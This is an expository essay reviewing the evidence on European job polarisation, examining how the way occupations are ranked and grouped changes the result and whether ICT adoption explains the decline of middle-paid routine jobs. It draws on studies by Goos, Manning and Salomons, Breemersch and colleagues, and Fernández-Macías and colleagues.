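# Job polarisation in Europe and the role of ICT adoption

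## What the claim says and what data it rests on

Job polarisation is growth in the employment shares of both high-paid and low-paid occupations while the middle-paid share falls. Economists first described it in the United States and Britain. From the late 2000s they also described it across western Europe, using data that begin in the early 1990s. The shrinking occupations are mostly office clerks, skilled manual workers and machine operators. The growing ones include managers, professionals and technicians among the high-paid, and carers, waiters and cleaners among the low-paid. Many economists attribute much of this to information and communication technology (ICT), which means the computers, communication equipment and software that firms use in production. Others point to offshoring, which means moving parts of production to other countries, or to competition from Chinese imports. Some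 doubt that most of Europe polarised.

The claim that ICT polarised European employment rests on five premises:

1. Middle-paid occupations lost employment share to both ends of the pay scale.
2. Middle-paid jobs are the routine ones, made up largely of tasks that follow rules explicit enough for a computer program to carry out.
3. ICT replaces workers in routine tasks and complements professional work, meaning that it makes professionals and managers more productive.
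4. Industries and firms that adopted more ICT changed their mix of occupations more.
5. They did so because of ICT.

These premises can fail separately. A country's job market could polarise without computers playing any part, for example if cheap imports closed the factories that employed its middle-paid workers. Premise 4 could also hold without premise 5. When a firm expands its research department, it hires engineers and buys them computers, but buying the computers doesn't cause the hiring.

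The European study that brings most of these premises together is *What Drives Labor Market Polarization in Advanced Countries* (Breemersch, Damijan and Konings, 2017). The researchers tested whether industries with more ICT, more offshoring or more exposure to China had polarised more across 19 European countries. In the version published under the same title in 2019, they attribute a third of the polarisation within European manufacturing industries to ICT adoption.

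### From skill bias to routine bias

Until the early 2000s, the standard account of how technology affects jobs was skill-biased technological change, the idea that technical progress raises demand for more educated workers relative to less educated ones. It had good evidence behind it, since industries, firms and even individual plants that took up computers also employed more graduates. But the usual formal version has only two kinds of worker, skilled and unskilled. Goos, Manning and Salomons (2011) point out in *Explaining Job Polarization* that it therefore cannot explain polarisation, because it has no middle group whose employment could shrink. Applied to the full range of occupations, the idea implies that employment growth should rise steadily with pay, so the lowest-paid jobs should not grow relative to the rest.

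Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, raised a more basic objection. They argued that skill bias merely labels the correlation between computers and graduates, without explaining what computers do that increases demand for educated people. Their own explanation starts from tasks. They call a task routine if a machine can accomplish it by following explicit programmed rules. Monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line is routine, and so is much of what bookkeepers and telephone operators used to do. Driving through city traffic and reading a scrawled cheque were not routine in 2003, because nobody could write down the rules that people follow to do them. A routine task can be harder for people to learn than a non-routine one, since bookkeeping takes some learning while most adults can read bad handwriting without training.

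On this account, computers take over routine tasks and raise the value of problem-solving and management that use their output. For example, a lawyer's research improves when case law can be searched quickly. Autor and colleagues tested this on American data for 1960 to 1998, but they still mainly wanted to explain the rising demand for college graduates.

In Britain, Goos and Manning (2004) took the step to polarisation in *Lousy and Lovely Jobs* by asking where routine jobs sit in the pay scale. They noted that craft work and bookkeeping require precision and were never the least-skilled jobs, whereas shelf filling needs hand-eye coordination that almost everyone has and machines lacked. To check, they divided American workers into thirds by the pay of their occupations. In the middle third, 63 per cent were in jobs with above-average routine cognitive content and 58 per cent in jobs with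 above-average routine manual content, more than in either of the other thirds. The share in jobs with above-average nonroutine cognitive content rose with pay, from 17 per cent in the bottom third to 88 per cent in the top third.

If computers replace routine work, employment in middle-paid jobs should shrink. Goos and Manning ranked about 370 British occupations by median wage and followed employment from the late 1970s to the late 1990s. Employment grew strongly in the best-paid fifth of jobs, grew somewhat in the worst-paid tenth, and declined in the middle. The pattern held when they counted hours instead of people, and when they looked at men and women separately. In the published article, Goos and Manning (2007) called the routine-task explanation a better one than skill bias, but allowed that other factors may also matter.

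Economists now call this routine-biased technological change, meaning technical progress that replaces labour in routine tasks, whatever the worker's skill. The argument depends heavily on premise 2, because the same use of computers would produce occupational upgrading (growth strongest in the best-paid jobs and weakest in the worst-paid) if routine jobs were the worst paid.

### Counting jobs and ranking them by pay

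Most of the cross-country evidence on European occupations comes from the EU Labour Force Survey. National statistical offices collect the data, and Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, checks and publishes the results. The survey covers about 1.7 million people each quarter, roughly 0.3 per cent of the population, and records their occupation, industry and hours of work. Eurostat rates comparability between countries as high but not perfect.

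Breemersch and colleagues sort eight broad groups from the International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO) into three pay bands, leaving out skilled farm workers and the armed forces. The table gives each group's average share of employment in the European countries they study and its score on an index of routine work, where a higher score means more routine work.

| Pay band | Occupation group | Examples | Share 1997 (%) | Share 2007 (%) | Routine index |
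|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Elementary occupations | Cleaners, porters, labourers | 10.2 | 10.7 | 2.11 |
| Low | Service and sales workers | Carers, waiters, shop assistants | 13.5 | 14.8 | −0.65 |
| Middle | Clerical support workers | Office and customer service clerks | 15.4 | 12.7 | 1.59 |
| Middle | Craft and related trades workers | Builders, metalworkers, printers | 17.5 | 14.2 | 1.53 |
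| Middle | Plant and machine operators | Assemblers, drivers | 13.5 | 13.0 | 1.85 |
| High | Technicians and associate professionals | Engineering and health technicians | 15.1 | 17.9 | −0.57 |
| High | Professionals | Engineers, doctors, teachers | 9.8 | 11.3 | −1.31 |
| High | Legislators, senior officials and managers | Company managers | 5.1 | 5.5 | −1.39 |

Breemersch and colleagues take the index of routine content in the last column as confirmation that the middle-paid jobs are the routine ones. The band averages support this, with a simple average of about 1.7 for the middle-paid groups, 0.7 for the low-paid and −1.1 for the high-paid. But the most routine single group is elementary occupations, which are at the bottom of the pay scale, and their share of employment rose. Premise 2 is therefore less secure than the averages suggest, because either the index describes such work badly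 or routine content alone does not determine which jobs disappear.

There is some reason to doubt the index, because it assumes that European workers do roughly what Americans in the same occupations did. Goos, Manning and Salomons, whose scores Breemersch and colleagues used, describe how they built it in the data appendix to the 2014 version of *Explaining Job Polarization*. They took ratings from the US Dictionary of Occupational Titles, a government catalogue of job descriptions, and compared each occupation's routine content with its abstract and manual content. They then used a series of conversion tables to assign the results to European occupation codes. Sostero (2025), in *Job tasks in the EU*, calls this kind of assumption questionable, though he is discussing O*NET, the American database that replaced the Dictionary.

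The Labour Force Survey files that Goos and colleagues used contain no earnings, so pay data also had to come from elsewhere. They took wages from two European household surveys, with separate sources for Germany and the UK, and averaged them across years and countries to produce a single ranking of occupations for the whole of western Europe. They justify using one ranking by showing that occupations have much the same pay order across countries. Their categories are finer than the eight groups above. The 2011 version has 21 occupations, of which four are low-paid, nine middling and eight high-paid.

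Researchers must judge where to draw these lines and whether to rank jobs by common or national wages. Such choices account for much of the dispute over whether Europe polarised, according to *Employment shifts in Europe from 1997 to 2021* (Torrejón Pérez, Hurley and colleagues, 2023).

### Industries, their computers and the breaks in the series

Industries have their own classification, NACE (a French acronym). Its broadest categories are sections such as manufacturing, construction, and hotels and restaurants. Two-digit codes divide these into narrower industries, such as chemicals and textiles within manufacturing.

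The usual source for ICT data is EU KLEMS, a database that compiles each industry's output, labour and capital from national statistics. It estimates the stock of ICT capital by adding each year's purchases to what remains of earlier ones after wear and obsolescence. Breemersch and colleagues measure the services of this capital per hour worked. In their data, financial firms used about eight times as much ICT per hour as manufacturers and nearly thirty times as much as construction firms.

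Michaels, Natraj and Van Reenen (2010), in *Has ICT Polarized Skill Demand*, instead divide ICT capital by value added, which is the value of an industry's output minus the goods and services it buys in. Either ratio can rise without new ICT investment if its denominator falls. An industry that lays off clerks and buys no computers will have more ICT per hour worked, and a slump in sales will raise ICT relative to value added.

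A bigger limitation is that EU KLEMS records computers by industry, not by job. Researchers can see that banking bought a lot of software and employed fewer clerks, but not whether the software did the clerks' work. EU KLEMS also classifies workers by education, not occupation, so Michaels and colleagues study middle-educated workers in eleven countries from 1980 to 2004. This group overlaps with middle-paid workers, but plenty of people belong to only one of the two.

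The data also have breaks, because the Labour Force Survey switched to a new version of its industry codes (NACE) in 2008 and of its occupation codes (ISCO) in 2011. An industry or occupation can appear to grow or shrink across those dates only because workers were reclassified. Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, found the change in occupation codes harder to bridge than the change in industry codes. It kept the old occupation codes for its own forecasts, warning that shifts in the new data might be statistical rather than real.

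Researchers have handled these breaks in different ways. Goos and colleagues converted the industry codes for 2008 to 2010 back to the old system and stopped before the occupation codes changed. They smoothed smaller jumps in individual countries, such as France in 2003 and Italy in 2004, by applying the growth rates after each jump to the level before it. Breemersch and colleagues ended their main comparisons in 2007, partly because of the industry codes and partly because they had no ICT data for later years. Torrejón Pérez and colleagues reach 2021 but treat 1997–2007, 2008–2010 and 2011–2019 as separate periods. There is another break in 2021, when new definitions of labour status came into force, but Eurostat has corrected the most important indicators for it.

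So the best-known estimates describe the computers and software of the 1990s and early 2000s.

### How to read the estimates

Most of the evidence on premises 4 and 5 consists of regression coefficients. A coefficient is the average difference in one quantity associated with a difference in another, holding the other measured quantities constant. For instance, Breemersch and colleagues relate the number of high-paid workers per middle-paid worker in manufacturing industries to ICT capital per hour, and find a coefficient of 0.128. Both quantities are in logarithms, so 10 per cent more ICT capital per hour goes with a ratio about 1.3 per cent higher, such as between 50 and 51 high-paid workers for every 100 middle-paid ones instead of 50.

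The standard error, which measures how far chance could have pushed the estimate off, is 0.054. As a rule of thumb, the data are compatible with any value within two standard errors of the estimate, here about 0.02 to 0.24. That range excludes zero, so economists would call the estimate "statistically significant", but it runs from a negligible association to one almost twice the headline figure. For low-paid workers relative to middle-paid ones, the same study has a coefficient of 0.003 with a standard error of 0.077. This isn't evidence for or against a link, since the range includes both zero and the headline figure of 0.128.

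Fixed effects are controls that remove everything constant within a group. Breemersch and colleagues use two sets. The first covers each industry in each country, so the regression compares Belgian chemicals, for example, with Belgian chemicals in other years, and permanent differences between industries drop out. The second covers each country in each year and removes whatever affected all of a country's manufacturing industries equally, such as a recession or a new employment law. When a few measures of labour market institutions replace the second set, the ICT coefficient is 0.250, nearly double the estimate with both sets. Much of the raw association therefore probably came from events that affected whole countries. Neither set accounts for a change specific to one industry in one country, such as a new export market that led Belgian chemical firms to hire scientists and buy computers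 in the same few years.

Autor and colleagues describe an experiment that would avoid this problem, in which the price of computing collapses in only one of two identical economies closed to trade. Nobody can run it, so researchers commonly use an instrumental variable instead, which is something that shifts ICT adoption but affects jobs in no other way. Michaels and colleagues use the ICT intensity of American industries at the start of their period. Industries that already relied heavily on computers in the United States in 1980 probably do work that suits computers, so falling prices should have led the same industries in Europe to buy more of them. Staffing decisions in Germany in the 1990s cannot have caused American computer use in 1980. Michaels and colleagues then take only the part of ICT growth that the American figures predict and test whether jobs changed along with it.

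The weak point is the assumption that the instrument affects jobs only through ICT. If the industries that computerised early in America were also ones where demand for graduates would have risen for reasons unrelated to computers, the estimated effect of ICT would wrongly include that rise. No statistical test can fully rule this out. Michaels and colleagues say they have no compelling natural experiment, and ask readers to treat their results "primarily as conditional correlations".

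## Whether European employment polarised

Nearly all researchers agree that middle-paid occupations lost employment share across most of western Europe from the early 1990s and that high-paid occupations gained it. They disagree mainly about whether low-paid work grew or shrank, even when they use the same survey.

### The case for polarisation across Europe

By the late 2000s there was evidence of job polarisation in the United States, Britain and West Germany, but little for the rest of Europe. Polarisation might have been limited to countries where top incomes had risen fast and the rich were hiring more people to serve them. To test this, Goos, Manning and Salomons tracked hours worked in 16 western European countries from 1993 to 2006 in *Job Polarization in Europe* (2009), using the same 21 occupations and three pay groups as their later work.

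On average across the countries, the middling occupations' share of all hours worked fell by 7.8 percentage points. The share of high-paid occupations rose by 6.2 points and that of low-paid occupations by 1.6. Metal and machinery workers, machine operators and office clerks each lost about two points. Among the low-paid occupations, personal and protective service workers gained 1.2 points and cleaners and similar workers gained 1.0, but sales staff lost 1.4.

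Goos and colleagues extended the period to 2010 in their 2014 article and again found widespread polarisation. Comparing two end years can mislead if one falls in a boom and the other in a slump, so they also plotted the change year by year. They found that employment in high-paid and low-paid occupations grew relative to the middle mostly as a steady trend, not in step with the business cycle.

The earlier table of Breemersch and colleagues' eight occupation groups also indicates polarisation. Adding up its rows by pay level gives a low-paid share that rose 1.8 points between 1997 and 2007, from 23.7 to 25.5 per cent. The middle-paid share fell 6.5 points, from 46.4 to 39.9 per cent, and the high-paid share rose 4.7 points, from 30.0 to 34.7 per cent. FEPS, a Brussels think tank, applied the groups from the 2014 article to later data and found polarisation in every country it covered, though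 at a slower pace after 2010.

In all these averages, low-paid occupations gained less than high-paid ones. High-paid occupations gained about 80 per cent of the share that middle-paid occupations lost in the 2009 study, and about 72 per cent (4.7 of 6.5 percentage points) in Breemersch and colleagues' table. Britain looks similar over a longer period. Salvatori's *The Anatomy of Job Polarisation in the UK* (2015) reports that high-paid occupations gained over 80 per cent of the share that middle-paid ones lost between 1979 and 2012.

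The overall gain in low-paid jobs was small, and many countries had none. Middle-paid jobs lost employment share in all 16 countries that Goos and colleagues studied in 2009, but low-paid and high-paid jobs both gained share in only eight: Belgium, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden and the UK. In Austria, Denmark, France, Italy and Luxembourg, the low-paid share also fell. In Finland, Ireland and Portugal, the high-paid share fell by about one percentage point or less.

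Goos and colleagues describe employment as polarising in almost every country because they compare low-paid and high-paid employment with the middle. The low-paid share rose relative to the middle everywhere except Italy, and the high-paid share did so everywhere except Portugal. This test is weaker than requiring growth at both ends, since a country can meet it while low-paid work shrinks, as long as middle-paid work shrinks faster. The OECD, summarising the research, says that both ends grew in many countries but not all.

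### Why adding the two ends together misleads

It is tempting to reduce polarisation to one number by adding the low-paid and high-paid shares. Call the three shares L, M and H. Everyone belongs to one of the groups, so:

L + M + H = 1, and therefore L + H = 1 − M.

The index rises by exactly as much as the middle-paid share of employment falls, so it does not show where the employment went.

The 2009 figures show that the index can be badly misleading. Austria and France have the largest rises, at 14.6 and 12.1 points, yet the low-paid share fell in both. The index rose by 9.1 points in Italy and 8.7 in Germany, so Italy would count as slightly more polarised, but the low-paid share fell by 8.2 points in Italy and rose by 3.1 in Germany. In Ireland the index rose by 5.5 points because low-paid work expanded while high-paid work shrank a little, which is closer to downgrading.

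A better approach is to measure the rise in high-paid employment relative to middle-paid employment (high-paid polarisation) separately from the rise in low-paid employment relative to middle-paid employment (low-paid polarisation). This distinguishes Italy from Germany, but both measures are ratios with middle-paid employment as the denominator, so each can rise even when the high-paid or low-paid group it tracks is shrinking. Establishing whether either group grew therefore requires looking at the three employment shares themselves.

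### The case for upgrading

The sociologist Enrique Fernández-Macías made the best-known challenge in 2012. Using the same survey for the same countries and period, he found three patterns instead of one. According to a summary by Torrejón Pérez and colleagues, employment polarised in continental Europe and upgraded in the Nordic countries and Luxembourg. Southern Europe combined the two patterns, with employment growing at both ends but more at the top.

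In 2019, Oesch and Piccitto called polarisation in Europe a myth. They studied Germany, Spain, Sweden and the UK from 1992 to 2015, ranking occupations separately by earnings, education, prestige and job satisfaction. They found clear upgrading in Germany, Spain and Sweden, but the result for the UK depended on which ranking they used.

Torrejón Pérez and colleagues, who include Fernández-Macías, then examined eight EU countries that together had just over two-thirds of EU employment in 2019. They ranked jobs by pay within each country, divided them into fifths of roughly equal size at the start of each period, and counted how many workers each fifth gained or lost. The table compares their findings with the 2009 figures from Goos and colleagues where the two overlap. "Mid-upgrading" means growth concentrated in the middle and upper parts of the pay scale.

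| Country | Goos and colleagues' change in low / middle / high share, 1993–2006 (points) | Pattern 1997–2007 | Pattern 2008–2010 | Pattern 2011–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech Republic | Not covered | Mild upgrading | Largest losses in second and top fifths | Polarisation, more growth at the top |
| France | −0.7 / −12.1 / +12.8 | Polarisation | Polarisation | Polarisation, more growth at the top |
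| Germany | +3.1 / −8.7 / +5.7 | Polarisation | Upgrading | Mid-upgrading |
| Ireland | +6.2 / −5.5 / −0.7 | Mid-upgrading | Polarisation | Polarisation, more growth at the top |
| Italy | −8.2 / −9.1 / +17.3 | Upgrading | Largest losses in second and top fifths | Polarisation, more growth at the bottom |
| Romania | Not covered | Losses, mostly in the middle three fifths | Losses throughout | Mid-upgrading |
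| Spain | +1.0 / −7.0 / +6.1 | Mid-upgrading | Polarisation | Polarisation, more growth at the bottom |
| Sweden | +1.9 / −6.9 / +5.0 | Upgrading | Upgrading | Upgrading |
| All eight | Not covered | Upgrading | Polarisation, top fifth still growing | Upgrading |

For the eight countries together, polarisation appears only during the financial crisis, when construction and manufacturing lost many middle-paid jobs. In the decade before the crisis, only Germany and France polarised. Torrejón Pérez and colleagues gave much the same account when they republished the study as a book chapter in 2025.

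The two sets of results for the years before the crisis agree on Germany and Italy but disagree on most other countries. Sweden and Spain polarised according to one and upgraded in some form according to the other. The results differ most on Ireland, where low-paid work grew most in one study and middle- and high-paid work grew most in the other. The Irish figure in the 2009 study is probably less reliable than most, because the usable data in the 2014 version start in 1998, and Goos and colleagues filled gaps like this in 2009 by projecting average growth rates. France is the most consistently polarised country in the later study, but its low-paid share fell in the earlier one.

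The same research group later extended its analysis beyond Europe. In *Global shifts in the employment structure*, Torrejón Pérez, Fernández-Macías and Hurley (2024) compared 17 countries and found consistent long-run polarisation only in France, the United States and South Korea. In *Work in the Digital Era* (2025), published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Fernández-Macías, González Vázquez and colleagues describe upgrading as the most common pattern across the EU. These publications do not independently confirm the 2023 study, since they share authors, methods and much of the European data with it.

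### Which choices produce the disagreement

According to Torrejón Pérez and colleagues, Fernández-Macías reached a different answer in 2012 through three small changes of method. He ranked jobs by pay within each country instead of across Europe, divided them into fifths instead of uneven groups, and followed jobs, defined as an occupation within a sector, instead of whole occupations. Because he made all three changes together, we can't tell from the comparison how much each one mattered.

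**One ranking or many.** In a hypothetical country with 100 workers, the number of carers rises from 30 to 33 over ten years, machine operators fall from 40 to 30, and engineers rise from 30 to 37. In Europe as a whole, carers earn the least and engineers the most, but in this country a generous public care system pays carers slightly more than machine operators.

| Ranking used | Low-paid | Middle-paid | High-paid | Result |
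|---|---|---|---|---|
| European pay | Carers, +3 | Machine operators, −10 | Engineers, +7 | Polarisation |
| National pay | Machine operators, −10 | Carers, +3 | Engineers, +7 | Upgrading |

Nobody's job differs between the two rows. All that has changed is which occupation counts as low-paid.

Occupations have much the same pay order across Europe, but the results can change if just one or two large occupations near a boundary between pay groups change places. Even so, using national rankings doesn't always eliminate the growth in low-paid work. Brekelmans and Petropoulos (2020), in *Occupational change, artificial intelligence and the geography of EU labour markets*, ranked occupations separately in 24 EU countries and followed them from 2002 to 2016. On average, middle-paid work fell substantially, high-paid work rose sharply and low-paid work still rose slightly.

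**Where to cut the ranking.** The size of the groups can matter as much as the order. Goos and colleagues' low-paid, middling and high-paid occupations held about 22, 49 and 29 per cent of hours in 1993. Their 2009 paper gives the change for each occupation across all 16 countries combined, so we can keep their data and ranking and simply move the boundaries. (The first row differs slightly from the averages above because large countries weigh more when the data are combined.)

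| Grouping | Hours in 1993, low / middle / high (%) | Change in low (points) | Change in middle (points) | Change in high (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original groups | 22 / 49 / 29 | +1.2 | −9.0 | +7.8 |
| Lowest-paid middling occupation moved to the low group | 25 / 46 / 29 | −0.1 | −7.6 | +7.8 |
| Groups as close to thirds as possible | 32 / 34 / 34 | −2.2 | −5.4 | +7.6 |

Moving just one occupation to a different pay group is enough to erase the gain in the low-paid share. That occupation, "other craft and related trades", includes bakers, cabinet-makers and tailors, and accounted for only 3 per cent of hours. When each group is close to a third of the total, the low-paid share falls by more than two percentage points.

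Even then, the middle third did worst, losing about 16 per cent of its original share while the bottom third lost about 7 per cent, so the result isn't upgrading in the full sense. The high-paid share rose by nearly eight points wherever one draws the lines between pay groups.

It seems a researcher can defend describing much of European employment as either polarising or upgrading. Brekelmans and Petropoulos describe their results as upgrading, although on average both ends grew and the middle shrank. They concede that calling this polarisation is debatable because "there is no clear criterion for such a qualification".

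Torrejón Pérez and colleagues define a job as an occupation within a sector, so an office clerk in construction and one in another sector hold different jobs, which may fall in different fifths. They argue that this gives more precise categories. Morris and Oesch (2025), in *Uneven shifts*, reject the approach. They see little reason to think that a cook in the transport industry has a job of radically different quality from one in hospitality. Crossing occupations with sectors also produces many nearly empty categories, such as teachers outside education, whose average pay is hard to estimate reliably.

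I doubt this choice explains much of the dispute. In 2009, Goos and colleagues also plotted occupations within industries, ranked by British pay, and still found polarisation for the 16 countries combined. Morris and Oesch use detailed occupations and find upgrading.

Researchers usually measure the quality of an occupation by its pay, but some sociologists prefer education. Morris and Oesch rank occupations by the average schooling of the people in them, partly because regional differences in prices distort pay. If wages in an occupation concentrated in London or Paris are high only because of the cost of living there, ranking by pay overstates its quality.

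Ranking jobs by education instead of pay probably matters most for factory work. A machine operator can earn a middling wage with little formal education, so a factory closure may remove jobs from the middle of a pay ranking but from the bottom of an education ranking. Morris and Oesch find that deindustrialisation removed mainly low-quality jobs, not mid-skilled ones, but their overall result hardly changes when they rank jobs by income. Brekelmans and Petropoulos question whether education, prestige or job satisfaction measures a job's skill level any better than income does.

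Goos and colleagues excluded farm workers and teachers from their 2014 analysis, along with the agriculture, public administration and education industries, because the data were incomplete or unreliable. The exclusions probably make employment look more polarised, since farm jobs are mostly low-paid and have been disappearing, while public services have added mainly well-paid jobs. Torrejón Pérez and colleagues include both. However, Goos and colleagues say that their results are qualitatively identical when they include the missing groups, which weakens this objection.

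The evidence supports half of premise 1 well. Middle-paid occupations, as economists usually define them, lost employment share, mostly to high-paid ones. The evidence that low-paid work also gained is much weaker. The gain is one or two percentage points in the studies that find it, it is absent in many countries, and it can disappear when one small occupation is moved to another group. An explanation of European employment therefore has to account mainly for the growth of high-paid work relative to the middle. Failing to predict a boom in low-paid jobs shouldn't count against it, because much of Europe had no such boom.

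### Differences within countries

National averages could conceal regions moving in opposite directions. Morris and Oesch looked for this in 69 regions of France, Italy, Spain and the UK between 1992 and 2018 (from 1996 in the UK). They ranked about 100 occupations in each country and divided each country's ranking into fifths. In every region, the top fifth's share of employment grew and the bottom fifth's shrank. The top fifth's share rose by more than 10 percentage points in 40 regions. When they ranked occupations by income instead, the only exceptions were Lazio and Sicily, where the bottom fifth's share grew very slightly.

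Their main sample leaves out people working fewer than 20 hours a week, which could matter because many low-paid service jobs are part-time. Lowering the limit to 10 hours made no real difference.

An earlier study by the Joint Research Centre and Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions, compared 130 regions in nine countries from 2002 to 2017 and found a much less uniform pattern. Fernández-Macías and colleagues report that about a third of the regions, including most of those in France, Sweden and the UK, polarised more than the nine-country average. Upgrading occurred mainly in Spain and Poland, largely because low-paid farm jobs were disappearing. In some German, Italian and Spanish regions, the share of high-paid work fell.

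The two studies also differ on capital cities. Professionals with money and little time buy meals, cleaning and childcare, so a concentration of them should create low-paid jobs nearby. The nine-country study found signs of this. Capital regions were the most likely to polarise, though they had more job growth at the top than at the bottom. Morris and Oesch found no such pattern in Paris, London, Madrid or anywhere else.

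The findings conflict partly because the studies use different comparisons. The nine-country study compares each region with a European average, so a region can look polarised because its low-paid share fell more slowly than elsewhere. Morris and Oesch compare each region with its own past. They also begin a decade earlier, when there were more farm and factory jobs left to lose.

The pattern also differed between groups of workers. In the eight countries that Torrejón Pérez and colleagues studied, women's employment upgraded in every period from 1997 to 2019, helped by the growth of professional jobs in health and education, while men's employment polarised from 2008 onwards. Brekelmans and Petropoulos find a similar split by education, with significant polarisation among workers without university degrees even though employment as a whole upgraded. They suggest that the growing number of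 graduates may have driven a large part of the overall upgrading. If so, changes in the supply of workers contributed to the upgrading as well as changes in employers' demand.

### The latest figures

Fernández-Macías and colleagues report that employment restructured more slowly after the financial crisis, between 2011 and 2019, than in either of the two preceding periods. They do not settle on a reason.

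Torrejón Pérez and colleagues found that during the pandemic, between the end of 2019 and the end of 2021, EU employment fell most in low-paid jobs and grew only in the best-paid fifth of jobs. Many of the losses were in shops, hotels, restaurants and travel, while people in well-paid office jobs could often work from home.

Figures for 21 EU countries up to 2022 show upgrading in capital, urban and rural regions alike. Low-paid employment fell significantly, high-paid employment rose notably, and mid-paid employment changed little. Low-paid employment fell most in capital and urban regions, which have more services that depend on personal contact. Fernández-Macías and colleagues regard this as a response to the pandemic rather than a new long-term trend.

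## Why computers might reduce middle-paid work

According to the task argument, as computing gets cheaper, employers use it to replace clerks and machine operators in routine tasks, while analysts and managers become more productive. Computing has little direct effect on cleaners, carers and waiters, which Frey and Osborne (2013) attribute in *The Future of Employment* to the flexibility and physical adaptability that such work requires.

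This argument does not predict that employers will want more cleaners. The low-paid share of jobs may rise simply because the middle shrinks, but any further growth needs another cause. Frey and Osborne cite American evidence that workers moved from middle-income factory jobs into low-income services. Demand from richer households could also contribute, but Goos and colleagues found only small effects of inequality in the 2011 version of their study. A typical rise in inequality within a country was associated with about 1.7 per cent more demand for health and social work over the whole period from 1993 to 2006.

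The argument also depends on cheaper machines reducing employment in the tasks they take over, which they don't always do. When a machine makes a task cheaper, firms have a reason to do more of it, and they may end up hiring.

### When cheaper capital costs jobs

Goos and colleagues built a model that separates these two effects. Each industry produces its output by combining tasks from a common list, in its own proportions. An insurer, for instance, needs a lot of claims processing and a fair amount of customer advice. Each task uses the labour of one occupation and some other input, which they call capital. This input can be software or workers abroad, so the model covers both computers and offshoring.

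Firms can therefore substitute at two levels. The insurer can use more software and fewer clerks within a task, or it can shift between tasks by processing claims more thoroughly and giving less advice. Economists measure how easily firms do this with an elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. Here ρ is the elasticity between labour and capital within a task, η is the elasticity between tasks, and κ is labour's share of a task's cost.

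Suppose the software for claims processing gets 10 per cent cheaper and wages make up half the cost of processing. Processing a claim then costs 5 per cent less. Clerks have become 5 per cent more expensive relative to the task they perform, so the insurer uses about ρ × 5 per cent fewer of them per claim. But processing has also become 5 per cent cheaper relative to advice, so the insurer uses about η × 5 per cent more of it relative to advice. The first effect reduces the number of clerks and the second raises it. In general, for small changes and fixed wages:

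% change in routine employment relative to other occupations in the industry ≈ (ρ − η) × (1 − κ) × % change in the cost of capital

Cheaper capital therefore reduces routine employment, relative to other jobs in the same industry, only if labour and capital are easier to substitute for each other within a task (ρ) than tasks are for one another (η). If the two elasticities are equal, the effects cancel out.

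The number of clerks also depends on sales. Suppose the insurer starts with 1,000 clerks and 1,000 advisers, processing makes up 40 per cent of its costs, and η is 0.5. It passes its savings on to customers, so policies get 2 per cent cheaper. Customers buy 0.4 per cent more when the price falls by 1 per cent. The table shows employment at each step, first for clerks who are easy to replace and then for clerks who are hard to replace.

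| Step | Clerks if ρ = 1.2 | Clerks if ρ = 0.3 | Advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software gets cheaper | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Software replaces clerks within claims processing | 940 | 985 | 1,000 |
| The insurer does more processing and gives less advice | 955 | 1,000 | 990 |
| Cheaper policies attract more customers | 963 | 1,008 | 998 |

In the first case, the number of clerks falls by about 3.5 per cent relative to advisers, matching the formula's result: (1.2 − 0.5) × 0.5 × 10. In the second, the insurer ends up with more clerks than before, although it has bought software that does part of their work.

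Extra sales matter more when firms can't change the mix of tasks. Goos and colleagues illustrate this with an example inspired by the economist Paul Krugman, in which every hamburger needs one bun and one patty. If a new technique halves the labour needed to make a patty, hamburgers get cheaper and people buy more of them. Bun-makers gain jobs, and patty-makers lose fewer than they would if sales stayed the same. In Europe, this protection for jobs appears to be small. In the 2014 version, Goos and colleagues estimate that a 1 per cent fall in an industry's relative price raises its output by only 0.42 per cent.

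### Whether the condition holds

The claim that ρ is larger than η is much less certain than the model's reputation suggests. Goos and colleagues infer η from how employment moves with an industry's costs, then work out ρ from how employment responds to wages. In 2011 they put η at 0.53 or 0.66 and ρ at 1.2 or 9.1, depending on how they dealt with wages. ρ is larger than η in both cases, but the second estimate of ρ is more than seven times the first.

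The appendix to the 2014 article has closer figures, with ρ at 0.79 (standard error 0.19) and η at 0.66 (standard error 0.14). If the errors in the underlying estimates are unrelated, the gap between the two elasticities has a standard error of about 0.3, more than twice the gap. A second regression in the appendix assumes that doubling all inputs doubles output. Its coefficients imply a ρ of about 0.59 and an η of 0.67, which reverses the order and violates the condition.

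In the main article, Goos and colleagues set ρ to 1 because, they say, their estimates are fairly close to 1. They also report that a more general version of the model explains about as much polarisation. This is a reasonable simplification, but it assumes much of what needs testing.

A better defence of the condition is that employment in routine occupations fell relative to other occupations in the same industries, as the model predicts if ρ is larger than η and capital for routine tasks got cheaper fastest. But this defence uses the fall in routine employment as evidence for the mechanism that is supposed to explain it.

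### Routine content against offshorability

To measure how fast routine occupations shrank, Goos and colleagues needed a score for each one. The 2014 index combines ratings from the American job dictionary. The routine part averages two of them, one for work to set limits, tolerances or standards and one for finger dexterity. The abstract part averages ratings for planning and for mathematics, and the manual part is a rating for coordination of eye, hand and foot. The index is:

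routine intensity = log(routine) − log(abstract) − log(manual)

They rescale it so that the average occupation scores 0 and the standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, is 1.

Goos and colleagues measure offshorability with ratings by trained coders, who judged how easily someone abroad could do a job. Mahutga, Curran and Roberts (2018), in *Job tasks and the comparative structure of income and employment*, list the features that led coders to decide a job had to stay in the country, such as meeting customers face to face or repairing buildings. Goos and colleagues checked the ratings against 415 news reports of European companies moving work abroad and found that occupations with higher ratings appeared more often.

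They then tested whether hours worked grew more slowly in occupations that scored higher on routine intensity or offshorability. With both measures in the regression, an occupation one standard deviation more routine than another grew 1.06 per cent a year more slowly (standard error 0.16). From 1993 to 2010, that would leave it about a sixth smaller than it would otherwise have been. The estimate for offshorability is +0.18 (standard error 0.19), which is the opposite sign from the one expected and statistically indistinguishable from zero. When routine intensity is left out of the regression, higher offshorability is associated with slower growth, by about 0.4 per cent a year. Routine jobs also tend to be offshorable (the correlation is 0.46), and with only 21 occupations it is hard to separate the two effects.

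None of these regressions includes a measure of computer use. Goos and colleagues multiply each occupation's fixed routineness score by a time trend and assume that more routine occupations experienced more technical progress. The estimate measures how much faster routine occupations shrank, whatever the reason. Only studies that measure ICT directly can link the decline to computers.

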